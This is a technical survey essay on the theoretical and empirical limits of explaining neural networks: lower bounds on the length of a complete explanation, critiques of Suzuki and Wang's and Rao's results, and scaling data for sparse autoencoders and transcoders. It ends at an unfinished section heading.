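Suppose someone trained a network that outputs the permanent of any 100 × 100 matrix. Its complete explanation could be a single sentence, "it computes the permanent", followed by the definition above. The explanation would be just as short if the smallest possible network needed 10³⁰ gates. A lower bound on circuits limits how quickly anyone can work out the permanent, and so how quickly they could use the definition to check the network's answers. It doesn't limit how briefly they can state what the network computes. (The definition also leaves out how the network gets its answers, which a researcher may want to know.)

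Circuit lower bounds apply to an explanation if it is a wiring diagram that shows every operation separately, because such a diagram is a circuit. A program can be much shorter, since one loop can stand for any number of identical operations.

A model's format affects how large it must be, even for easy functions. People often recommend decision trees as models that anyone can read. A decision tree tests one input bit, uses the result to choose the next bit to test, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If a tree for parity reached a leaf without testing some bit, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the tree's output. Every path must therefore test all *n* bits, so the tree has 2ⁿ leaves.

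| Description of the parity of 100 bits | Size |
| --- | --- |
| In words | One sentence |
| XOR gates | 99 gates |
| Two layers of threshold gates | 101 gates |
| Three layers of AND and OR gates | 10,753 gates are enough |
| Two layers of AND and OR gates | About 6 × 10²⁹ gates |
| Decision tree | About 10³⁰ leaves |

A network that computes parity is simple to describe, even if every decision tree for the same function has at least 10³⁰ leaves. A researcher who had proved only the bound on leaves might wrongly conclude that nobody could ever understand the network. A lower bound for one format implies little about other formats unless someone also shows that translating between them increases the size only slightly.

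A complete explanation of a random function must be about as long as its table of outputs, whatever the format, because the table contains 2ⁿ random bits for n input bits. With 20 input bits, the table is 131 kilobytes. The smallest circuit would have tens of thousands of gates, and a list of those gates and their connections would be about as long as the table. A trained model isn't a random function, since it predicts unseen data well, but any random digits it has memorised are just as hard to shorten.

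## A lower bound on the length of a complete explanation

Anyone with a complete explanation of a model could use it to recite whatever the model has memorised, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that material. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend this argument from reciting to any task. They prove a "quadrilemma" of four conditions that can't all hold at once: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to the model's behaviour.

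It is easy to satisfy three of them. In slides for a talk on the paper, Suzuki and Wang describe a chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI". One sentence explains it completely, but it performs badly. A program whose task is to repeat the user's prompt also has a complete one-sentence explanation, and it performs perfectly, but the task is trivial. The code and weights of a good chatbot are a completely faithful explanation, but nobody can read them. Existing methods usually produce explanations that are not completely faithful. LIME, for example, approximates a model near one input with a weighted sum of a few features.

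### Defining the four conditions

Suzuki and Wang define AI as any program that takes an input *x*, possibly uses random numbers, and produces an output *y*. This includes language models and image generators. Q(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the program gives output *y* for input *x*.

They measure performance by perplexity, which is 1/Q(*y*|*x*) for the correct output *y*. Its logarithm, log-perplexity, is the log loss that developers minimise in training. Log-perplexity is 10 bits for a model that gives the correct output a probability of 1/1,024, and 0 for a model that is certain of it.

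The complexity of the environment is the average of C(*y*|*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints the correct output *y* when given the input *x*. (C is a version of Kolmogorov complexity that differs from K by at most a logarithmic amount.) A short program can work out the answer to a multiplication problem, however many digits the answer has, but a program asked for a stranger's telephone number has to contain most of the digits.

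Suzuki and Wang define complete faithfulness using an interpreter fixed in advance, a program that reads the explanation and calculates the probability of any output to any requested precision. Requiring only that different models have different explanations would not be enough, because one could then number all the models and offer "model 17" as an explanation.

They don't define interpretability. They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, so if no complete explanation is short, none is interpretable.

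### How much a person can read and remember

People read English nonfiction at about 238 words, or roughly 1,100 characters, a minute. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, at 7 bits per character. A model with one billion weights, which they consider small, takes up 16 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, so reading it would take four years. A model with seven billion weights would take seven years, even with each weight rounded to 4 bits.

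People can remember far less than they can read. In 2015, Rajveer Meena recited 70,000 digits of π, or about 233,000 bits, which is the record Suzuki and Wang cite.

These figures show that nobody can usefully read a model's weights. But a complete explanation can be far shorter than the weights. AlphaZero's training program is one example. Suzuki and Wang therefore need their theorem to rule out short explanations.

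### The inequality and its proof

Let *e* be a complete explanation of how the model responds to input *x*, and let |*e*| be its length in bits. Then, for every output *y*,

−log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) + |*e*| + 2 log₂(|*e*| + 1) ≥ C(*y*|*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is a negative constant that is the same for every model, input and output. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs and outputs. Ignoring the small terms, log-perplexity plus explanation length must be at least the complexity of the output.

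For example, suppose the shortest program that prints the correct output is 100,000 bits long, and the model gives that output a probability of 2^−20,000. The log-perplexity is 20,000 bits, so the explanation must be at least about 80,000 bits long. The logarithmic term lowers this bound by only 33 bits, and the constant lowers it by a fixed amount.

The proof uses the explanation to compress *y*. Suppose a sender wants to transmit *y* to a receiver who already has *x*. The sender transmits the explanation, followed by a codeword for *y*. As in arithmetic coding, the codeword is a binary number that identifies *y*'s slice of the interval from 0 to 1. The codeword takes fewer than −log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) + 4 bits, including an allowance for rounding in the interpreter's calculations. To decode it, the receiver runs the interpreter on the explanation, which gives the probability of each possible output.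 The receiver uses these probabilities to work out the slices in a fixed order until one matches the codeword, and so recovers *y*.

The decoding instructions, the explanation and the codeword together make up a program that prints *y* when given *x*. By definition, no such program is shorter than C(*y*|*x*), so the three lengths must add up to at least that much. The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the codeword begins, and the constant accounts for the decoding instructions.

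The core of this inequality was already known. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states that K(*x*) ≤ −log P(*x*) + K(P), up to a constant, for any computable distribution P, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses this bound to relate complexity to entropy. Suzuki and Wang apply it to models that respond to prompts and to explanations written for people.

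### The interpreter's share

The decoding instructions include the interpreter, which can be very long. An ordinary Python interpreter is enough for explanations written in Python, but explanations in English need a program that can interpret English, and the programs that do this well are language models with billions of weights. Suzuki and Wang subtract the interpreter's length three times in their constant, although a slightly more careful calculation would subtract it about once. Either way, if the interpreter is 16 billion bits long, the theorem gives no useful minimum for a model whose behaviour would otherwise require 20 million bits.

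Explanations can be short when readers already know a lot. A reader who is told that a model can correctly name the capital of every country can use an atlas to predict its answers to nearly 200 questions, but would need a list without one. An interpreter's knowledge doesn't help, however, with random numbers that someone draws after fixing the interpreter. Those numbers are almost certainly incompressible even for someone who has the interpreter, so we don't need to subtract its length.

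### One answer and a million answers

Suzuki and Wang's theorem goes further than the argument that a complete explanation is a program for the whole function, because it applies even to an explanation of how a model responds to a single prompt. But the minimum length it gives for one prompt is never much more than the length of the output, because the program "print *y*" is only slightly longer than *y*. For a reply of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each, the minimum can't exceed about 24,000 bits, however large the model is. Averaging over many prompts doesn't change this, because the averaged inequality allows a separate explanation for each prompt.

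(The theorem can also cover a model's internal steps. Suzuki and Wang point out that one can treat the activations as part of the output. The output is then much longer, and the minimum may be too, but it still can't exceed the length of the shortest program for the network by more than a constant.)

Suppose a company gives each of a million customers a random 20-bit number, and a model learns to state every customer's number with certainty. For a question about one customer, the log-perplexity is 0 and the complexity of the answer is about 20 bits. The explanation therefore needs about 20 bits, and "the answer is 731,204" is long enough. In practice, the constant in the theorem is larger than 20 bits, so the theorem sets no minimum length for this explanation.

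Suzuki and Wang extend their result to whole models by noting that an explanation of a whole model can't be much shorter than an explanation for a single prompt. In this example, that gives a minimum of only 20 bits. Putting all the questions into one prompt gives a much higher minimum. The correct output is then a list of 20 million bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can print it. A complete explanation of the model must therefore be at least about 20 million bits long, or 2.5 megabytes. In general, *N* unrelated 20-bit facts require about 20*N* bits. The constant is subtracted only once, so it becomes negligible as *N* grows.

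A less reliable model can have a shorter explanation. The table shows the minimum length for a million facts if the model gives every correct answer the same probability.

| Probability of each correct answer | Log-perplexity per answer | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 bits | 20 million bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 19 million bits |
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 10 million bits |
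| 1/1,048,576 (pure guessing) | 20 bits | None |

At the speed that Suzuki and Wang assume, reading 20 million bits takes about 44 hours, but remembering them would mean memorising 86 times as much as Meena's record. Whether such a long explanation is interpretable depends on what it is for. It could consist of one sentence ("it looks up the customer's number in this list") and the list. Anyone could use it to understand how the model behaves and to look up a particular answer, even though nobody could memorise it.

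Suzuki and Wang assume that an excessively long explanation is uninterpretable whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long explanation might be regular, like "01" written a million times, and reply that a short program could then replace it. This reply doesn't apply to the list of customers, which has no regularity but is easy to use.

### Facts in real models

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models that closely resemble this example. They generated random facts that each link a subject and a relation to an object, in the form "Paris, capital of, France", and looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn all of them. The largest test had 49,920 facts and 16,640 possible objects. Each fact contains about 14 bits, which makes 700,000 bits in total, or three times Meena's record. The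 model that learned them has about 320,000 weights, so it stores roughly 2.2 bits of facts per weight.

If the facts had come from coin tosses, every complete explanation of this model would have to be at least about 700,000 bits long. That is about a seventh of the length of the weights, which take up about 5 million bits at 16 bits each. But programmers normally produce such facts with a pseudorandom generator, so, as with AlphaZero, the training code and the random seed are a much shorter complete explanation, perhaps only a few kilobytes long. Someone who had only the model couldn't feasibly recover the seed and would still need something close to the full list of facts.

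Facts take fewer bits when some of them follow from others. In another test, Basareh and colleagues made every relation symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half of the facts followed from the other half. Narrower transformers could then learn the same number of facts, except with the smallest datasets. A complete explanation could also be shorter, because it could list one fact from each pair and add that the relations are symmetric.

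In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation in a way that matches Suzuki and Wang's inequality. They trained models on random sequences and calculated how many bits each model saved in describing the data. For random data, this saving is the output's complexity minus the log-perplexity, which is the minimum length of a complete explanation. As the datasets grew, the saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model stored 25 million bits in 6.86 million weights, which take up 110 million bits at 16 bits each.

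If a model with a billion weights were full of random facts at this rate, a complete explanation would need at least 3.6 billion bits and take almost 11 months of nonstop reading. But language models learn from ordinary text, and much of what they learn isn't random. Morris and colleagues found that once a text dataset exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less about individual passages and learns more about general patterns, which may have much shorter descriptions.

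Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that isolated real-world facts are nearly as hard to compress as random ones. The year an institution was founded, for example, might be any of about 500, so stating it takes about 9 bits, and general knowledge can't reduce that by much. Li tested models on questions ranging from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Among 93 models with published weights, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights. Newer models didn't know significantly more than older ones of the same size, even though small models have rapidly caught up with older, larger ones on reasoning benchmarks.

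This is evidence that better training methods have compressed skills much more than facts. It suggests that a list of facts would take up a large part of any complete explanation of a language model, though it doesn't prove that the facts have no shorter description. A reader with a good encyclopedia could use a shorter explanation, which would only have to state which of the encyclopedia's facts the model has stored and what it outputs when it lacks the relevant fact.

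### Why unpredictable outputs don't require long explanations

Suppose a model must predict 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The outcome almost certainly has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible model gives every sequence a probability of 2^−1,000, so its log-perplexity is also 1,000 bits. The two cancel out in the inequality, and the short explanation "every sequence is equally likely" is complete. A complex output requires a long explanation only if the model predicts it better than a short description could.

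Entropy measures how unpredictable the correct outputs are on average, and no model's average log-perplexity can be lower than the entropy. Suzuki and Wang point out that if their inequality had entropy in place of complexity, it would hold even for an explanation of length zero. The actual inequality gives a useful minimum length only when the average complexity exceeds the entropy. For the customer numbers, the complexity is 20 million bits, but the entropy is zero because each question has one fixed answer.

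*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that average complexity exceeds entropy by at most the complexity of the true distribution, up to a constant. That complexity is the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. The averaged inequality therefore never requires an explanation longer than this program. This makes sense because the program would itself be an ideal predictor and a complete explanation of that predictor.

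### Why the true distribution is the wrong measure

The complexity of the true distribution, which might seem a simpler measure of the environment, sets a lower bound on explanation length only for models that match the true probabilities exactly. A model with a shorter explanation can't have the lowest possible log-perplexity, but it can come extremely close.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3000000000 followed by a million random digits. An exact description of this coin takes about 3.3 million bits. A model that predicts heads with probability 0.3 has a very short explanation, and its average log-perplexity is less than 10⁻¹⁸ bits per toss above the minimum.

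Suzuki and Wang prove that the same thing can happen with arbitrarily complex distributions. They start with a simple distribution over all possible outputs and move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another that is enormously complex. Any program for the new distribution can be used to find the complex output, which is the first one, in order, whose probability has risen. The new distribution is therefore at least about as complex as that output. But the simple distribution still predicts almost perfectly if the amount moved is small enough. The complexity of the true distribution is therefore a poor guide to how long the explanation of a nearly perfect model must be.

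### Computing time and the evidence from language models

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the average complexity of correct outputs for a realistic task. The theorem shows that if this complexity is far greater than a model's log-perplexity, every complete explanation is long. Suzuki and Wang can only hypothesize that conversation or translation meets this condition. Their empirical evidence is that no program generated text well enough before large language models.

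This is reasonable evidence that no short program can write good text quickly, but the definition of C(*y*|*x*) sets no time limit. If a short program could write good text but took longer than the age of the universe to produce a sentence, nobody would have noticed that it worked, and the complexity of good text would still be low.

Perfect chess, for example, is a simple environment by Suzuki and Wang's measure, because the minimax program is so short. Their theorem therefore never requires an explanation of a perfect player to be longer than a page or two, and it can't show why AlphaZero needs tens of millions of weights. Suzuki and Wang leave computing time to future work.

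### Explaining the parts that matter

Suzuki and Wang expect most applications of large models to involve complex tasks, and they consider both good performance and short explanations essential. They conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They also conclude that regulators should assume explanations are incomplete. Where somewhat worse performance is acceptable, developers could instead use a simpler model with a short, complete explanation.

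The customer numbers show why this advice is plausible. An auditor who wants to know whether the model reveals numbers to strangers doesn't need the numbers themselves, and leaving them out removes nearly all of the 20 million bits. But the theorem doesn't show that the important parts of a model always have a short explanation. If the rule for deciding who may see a number were as irregular as the numbers, an exact explanation of it would be long too.

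Complete faithfulness is also a very strict requirement. The explanation must give every probability to any precision, so even a copy of the model with its weights rounded to 8 bits would fail. But the explanation must still be long if the requirement is relaxed slightly. The proof uses only the probabilities that the interpreter calculates from the explanation, so it also applies to an inaccurate explanation, treated as a predictor. An explanation that predicts the customers' numbers as well as the model does must be about 20 million bits long, even if it is wrong about everything else the model does. Suzuki and Wang leave open how to measure partial faithfulness and what limits apply to partially faithful explanations.

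## How error falls as an explanation grows

The minimum length of a complete explanation is only one point on a curve, the length at which the error reaches zero. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to describe the rest of the curve. For Rao, an explanation is any function that approximates the model, and its length is its Kolmogorov complexity. Two quantities describe the trade-off:

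- ε(*k*) is the smallest error that any explanation of at most *k* bits can achieve.
- κ(δ) is the length of the shortest explanation with an error of at most δ.

Both describe the same curve, because some explanation of at most *k* bits achieves error δ exactly when κ(δ) ≤ *k*.

The shape of the curve depends on how one measures error. Average error weights each input by how often it occurs, while worst-case error is the largest error on any input. In the model that answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions, four in five answers are "no" and there is no other pattern. A standard formula for lossy compression gives the length an explanation needs for each share of wrong answers. But the worst-case error is 1 if the explanation gets even one answer wrong.

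| Length of explanation | Share of answers wrong | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few characters ("it says no") | 20% | 1 |
| 2,500 bits | 10% | 1 |
| 4,400 bits | 5% | 1 |
| 6,400 bits | 1% | 1 |
| 7,200 bits | 0% | 0 |

Average error falls steadily as the explanation grows, but worst-case error stays at its maximum until the explanation is complete. Several of Rao's conclusions hold only for worst-case error.

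### Shorter explanations must be wrong somewhere

Rao's complexity gap theorem states that any explanation significantly simpler than the model differs from it on at least one input. In other words, a complete explanation can't be shorter than the model's Kolmogorov complexity.

For a model that answers yes or no, every shorter explanation therefore has a worst-case error of 1. Rao shows more generally that this error is at least the smallest possible distance between one of the model's outputs and any different output. If outputs can vary continuously, that distance is zero, because a different output can be arbitrarily close, and the theorem gives no useful minimum.

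We can conclude much less about average error. An explanation that is wrong about one input in a billion may have an average error of one in a billion. The average error can even be zero if the model behaves irregularly only on inputs that never occur. Rao argues that an average error of zero still requires an explanation as complex as the model, but the proof assumes that a short program could correct the outputs on those unused inputs, which there is no reason to expect.

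Rao's claim about the average error of explanations of random functions can't be right. Suppose coin tosses determine a yes-or-no answer for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs of *n* bits. Rao claims that for nearly every such function, explanations of almost any length below 2ⁿ bits have an average error of at least 1/4. But an explanation that lists three quarters of the answers and gives "no" for the rest is wrong on only about one eighth of the inputs.

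The proof does establish a weaker result. Any one explanation has a probability of at most e^(−2ⁿ/8) of matching three quarters of the random answers. There are fewer than 2^(*k*+1) explanations of up to *k* bits, so almost certainly none of them matches that many if *k* is below about 0.18 × 2ⁿ. For 20 input bits, every explanation shorter than about 23 kilobytes, or 18% of the full table of answers, is almost certainly wrong at least a quarter of the time.

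### Smooth functions with many inputs

Unlike random functions, most models often produce similar outputs for similar inputs. Rao considers functions that take *d* numbers between 0 and 1 and whose output changes by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs. One can explain such a function by dividing the input space into small cubes and listing one output for each. To keep the error below δ, the grid needs about *L*√*d*/(2δ) cubes along each side. With *L* = 1 and δ = 0.1, the whole grid has 5 cubes for one input number, 10,000 for four and 38 billion for nine.

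Rao concludes that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, *d*. But the grid only shows that an explanation of this length is *sufficient*. A function that always outputs zero is perfectly smooth and has a one-line explanation for any number of inputs. Rao also offers a lower bound, which grows only in proportion to *d*. This bound fails for the zero function because the proof assumes that the output always changes as fast as the limit allows.

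Some smooth functions need exponentially long explanations. One example divides the space into 4^*d* cubes and puts a small bump in the middle of each, pointing up or down according to a coin toss. With *L* = 1, the bumps can be 1/8 high. An explanation with a worst-case error below 1/8 reveals the direction of every bump, so it almost certainly needs about one bit per bump, or about a million bits for ten inputs.

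This function is much easier to explain if we measure average error. In ten dimensions the bumps fill only about 0.25% of the space, so the explanation "the output is zero" has an average error below 0.0001. Other smooth functions still need very long explanations to reach a small enough average error, but high dimension alone doesn't make a model hard to explain.

Real inputs may also occupy few of the available dimensions. A photograph of an object can contain millions of pixel values, but if only the viewing direction changes, two angles determine them all. Rao proves that if the inputs lie in a set of dimension *b*, the length needed grows roughly as (1/δ)^*b*, whatever the number of input values. In Rao's example, 1,000-dimensional data lie near a ten-dimensional surface, so the exponent is 10 rather than 1,000. Even so, dividing each of the ten dimensions into ten pieces gives ten billion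 pieces in total. The proof requires a smooth model and inputs that lie exactly on the surface.

Local explanations, which cover only inputs near a particular one, can be shorter still. If the output changes by less than δ within a distance *r* of that input, a single number is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao claims that the length grows only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ, because a program can work out which small region an input belongs to and return the right value. But the program must in general store a value for each region, and the number of regions grows as (*Lr*/δ)^*d*, so in ten dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies it by about 1,000. Someone refused a loan can get a short, accurate account of what small changes to the application would do, but Rao's proof doesn't show that the same is true for large changes.

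| Rao's result | With worst-case error | With average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An explanation simpler than the model has some error | True | True only if every input can occur, and the error may be tiny |
| A random yes-or-no function has no good short explanation | True | True up to about 18% of the table's length |
| A grid is enough to explain a smooth function | True | True |
| Smooth functions need exponentially long explanations | True of some functions, by a different proof | True of some functions if the tolerance is small enough |

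### Rules about explanations

Rao applies these results to regulation and concludes that no framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error at once. Rao argues that unrestricted capabilities allow a model to become too complex for any person to understand, so every explanation that a person could understand must be wrong somewhere.

This proof works only for worst-case error, because an explanation can be wrong somewhere and still have a negligible average error. Rao adds that the error becomes significant as the gap between the model's complexity and human limits widens, but the minimum in the theorem doesn't depend on the size of the gap. The argument also assumes that capability requires complexity, but the minimax program for perfect chess is short.

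Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. This would conflict with demands for accuracy, as Rao suggests it may, only if regulators insisted on a short explanation that matched the system on every input. Rao sensibly recommends that a rule state how long an explanation may be, how much error it may have and which inputs it must cover. Regulators can show that such a rule is achievable by finding one explanation that meets it. Proving that a rule is unachievable is much harder, because it would prove that the model is complex, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs beyond a few thousand bits.

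### Rewriting activations as features

Rao also states a formula in which error falls as a power of the explanation's size, but the proof assumes the scaling it is meant to establish. For language models, researchers have to measure how error falls with size, usually for internal activations. In Llama-3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers.

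Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis, called superposition, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It has a dictionary of many thousands of candidate features, each with its own direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. For an activation *x*, it computes

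*a* = σ(W₁*x* + *b*₁) and *x̂* = W₂*a* + *b*₂.

The first step gives every feature a score, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. The second multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds the results. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that training rewards a close match between *x̂* and *x* while keeping the number of active features low. For each feature, researchers then look for a label that fits the texts on which it is active.

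An SAE describes an activation but not how the model computes it. A transcoder instead predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input, so it can replace the block. An MLP block is the part of each layer that processes one token at a time through a large set of neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature detected at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP blocks.

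The length of these explanations includes both the description of each activation and the dictionary needed to read it. Stating which 32 features are active, from a dictionary of about 131,000, takes around 430 bits, and giving their scores at 8 bits each takes another 256. Together that is about 1% of the 65,536 bits in the original activation. But the dictionary contains about a billion numbers for this one layer.

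### Larger dictionaries bring smaller gains

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) measured how error changes with dictionary size. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B with an average of 32 active features per token. Their main measure is explained variance, which is 0 for an explanation that always gives the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The table shows one minus the explained variance for their largest training budget.

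| Features in the dictionary | Variance left unexplained |
| --- | --- |
| 16,000 | 34.7% |
| 32,000 | 31.9% |
| 64,000 | 29.7% |
| 128,000 | 28.0% |

Successive doublings of the dictionary's size removed 8%, 7% and 6% of the remaining error. The formula that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to 96 training runs levels off at an explained variance of 0.760, so 24% of the variance would stay unexplained even with unlimited dictionary size and data. This limit is a long extrapolation from an eightfold range of dictionary sizes. The largest dictionary was also still improving with more training, which makes the curve look flatter than it is.

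The limit also depends on how many features may be active at once. A different type of SAE, with 32,000 features and about 100 active per token, reached 0.763, which is above the fitted ceiling for 32 active features. At the same training budget, it explained 8 percentage points more variance than the standard SAE of that size, while quadrupling the standard SAE's dictionary added only 3. Part of the gain may come from the different type of SAE, but using more features to describe each activation seems to reduce the error more than enlarging the dictionary does.

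Results vary between models and layers. With 32,000 features and 32 active, the unexplained share ranged from 20% in Qwen3-1.7B to 32% in the middle of Llama-3.1 8B. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Layer TopK*. With 10 active features per token in each layer, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers but above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder distribute the same total of 360 active features freely across layers lowered the average from 27.64% to 27.07%. An older method left 32.17% unexplained even with 452 features.

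Such errors also occur outside language models. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes sparse replacements for the parts of a chess model, each with an explained variance above 0.6.

The first scaling studies, in 2024, found the same slow improvement. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a formula to SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-4, which Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write as

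error = A(*k*) × *n*^(−α(*k*)) + B(*k*),

where *n* is the number of features in the dictionary and *k* the number active at once. B(*k*) is a floor that no larger dictionary can remove. With 50 active features, α was 0.181, so halving the error above the floor takes a dictionary about 46 times as large.

### Reconstructing activations and reproducing behaviour

Reconstruction error counts every part of an activation, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers therefore also run the model on the reconstructed activations and measure how well it predicts text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a common measure, the share of loss recovered, which compares the model's loss on the reconstructions with its loss when the activations are set to zero. Suppose the loss is normally 2 bits per token, 12 with the activations at zero, and 2.5 with the reconstructions. The SAE has then recovered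 9.5 of the 10 bits added by zeroing, or 95%.

This measure makes reconstructions look better than they are, because it compares them with zeroing the activations, which badly damages a model. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. Yet GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Zaher and colleagues also cite work in which reconstruction errors increased a model's loss several times as much as random errors of the same size.

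Replacing all the MLP blocks is a harder test, because errors from one layer feed into the next. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a model with cross-layer transcoders in place of all its MLP blocks had the same top prediction as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Researchers can make the replacement match the original exactly on one prompt, but only by reusing the original's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information between tokens, and adding back the errors, which remain unexplained.

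Agreement can be far higher on a narrow task. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a transcoder version of a model with 0.6 billion weights matched the original's top prediction 98.7% of the time on prompts from the study's memory tasks. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so this doesn't show how much of the difference in agreement comes from the narrower task.

A replacement with lower reconstruction error doesn't always behave more like the original. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block, about 50 per token, and trained a simple linear correction to their combined output. These models left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but their predictions were closer to the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect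 the model's behaviour. Transcoders were better at picking out very specific concepts. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, the transcoder had a feature that responded to the phrase, but there was almost never a single neuron that did.

They also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points and looked for features that appeared both times. About 30% of features had a close match in the other run when the transcoders had 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when they had a million. Most of the features added by the larger dictionary therefore depended on the random start, so it is hard to regard them as parts of the model that the transcoder discovered. Many of the features that recurred corresponded to single neurons in the original model.

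### A slow decline with no proven floor

In the measured curves, error seems to fall slowly, which current methods make worse, and nobody has shown that it levels off at a fixed floor. In principle, a large enough dictionary could remove all the error. A language model with a fixed context window has finitely many possible activations. If they are all scaled to the same length, as Koriagin and colleagues do, an SAE could have a separate feature for each one and reproduce it exactly. Such an SAE would be an astronomically large lookup table that explained nothing, but because it is possible in principle, a fitted floor can only describe dictionaries of roughly the sizes people train.

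Zaher and colleagues suggest why the decline is slow. They analysed 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and compared the errors with the shape of the activations at each layer. If activations lie on a curved surface, an SAE has to approximate it by adding up a few straight directions, much as short straight lines can approximate a circle. Larger dictionaries helped less at layers where the activations were more curved or had more dimensions.

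Those properties tend to occur together in real models, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose properties they could vary separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, in line with Rao's result for inputs that occupy few dimensions. Curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary, and the SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

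In the Gemma models, only six layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate a floor. Within each model, the estimates were higher where the activations were more curved and had more dimensions. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the floor would persist with dictionaries of unlimited size. Even if it did, it would limit explanations that add up straight directions, and an explanation that described the curves themselves might avoid it.

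Training methods are another source of error. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that each MLP output is exactly a sum of a few vectors from a known list of 8,192. An SAE, the standard method for finding such a list, could therefore have recovered it perfectly with 8,192 features, but the trained SAEs scored between 0.365 and 0.469 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoders did better in every configuration. Some of the unexplained variance in ordinary language models may have the same cause, but nobody knows how much.

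### Counting the length of an explanation

The number of active features is only a rough measure of length, because it leaves out the dictionary. Judged only on accuracy and sparsity, the best SAE would be one with a feature for every activation, since it would need only one active feature at a time. In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed judging SAEs by minimum description length instead, so that the best SAE is the one that describes the activations to a given accuracy in the fewest bits. When they tried this on images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used features for sections of pen strokes, rather than tiny fragments or whole memorised digits.

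*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from activations to whole models. It describes a model as a diagram of components and connections. The model's compositional description length is the number of bits needed to state the connections and what each component computes, plus the number needed to translate the components into concepts that a person understands. The aim is to minimise this total while keeping the error below a chosen limit. The minimum resembles Rao's κ(δ), but it also includes the reader's effort.

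The worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each component or connection counts as 16 bits.

| Description of the classifier | Diagram | Weights | Structural cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single block | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| A shared block that feeds an animal part and a colour part | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
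| The same without the link from the shared block to the colour part | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

Splitting the single block makes the diagram longer but shortens the list of weights by more. Removing the unnecessary link shortens both, and the reader can then understand how the classifier recognises colours without studying how it recognises animals.

By this standard, cross-layer transcoders are large. Zhuo and colleagues trained one with 32,768 features at each of 36 layers, and each feature has a separate direction for every layer it can affect. The transcoder has roughly 94 billion parameters in total, more than ten times as many as the model has. Its explanation of what the model does on one prompt may be short, but only for someone who already has labels for the features involved.

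Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to match each component, not just the final output. They argue that someone who can reconstruct every component can also reconstruct the whole. This holds if the reconstructions are exact, but small errors can build up when many components feed into one another, as they do when transcoders replace every MLP block.

The total is also an upper bound on the length of the explanation, so a model with a high score may still have a short one. And only the structural cost is actually calculated, so two diagrams with the same structural cost could differ greatly in how much a person learns from them, and the framework can't measure that difference. Gauderis and colleagues prove that simplifying the diagram improves the explanation exactly when it reduces the structural cost by at least as much as it raises the interpretive cost, which follows directly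 from adding the two. They can guarantee an improvement only by assuming a code that gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to interpret, and nobody has such a code. Scoring explanations by the proofs they make possible avoids this problem, because a computer can check a proof.

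## The cost of finding an explanation inside a network

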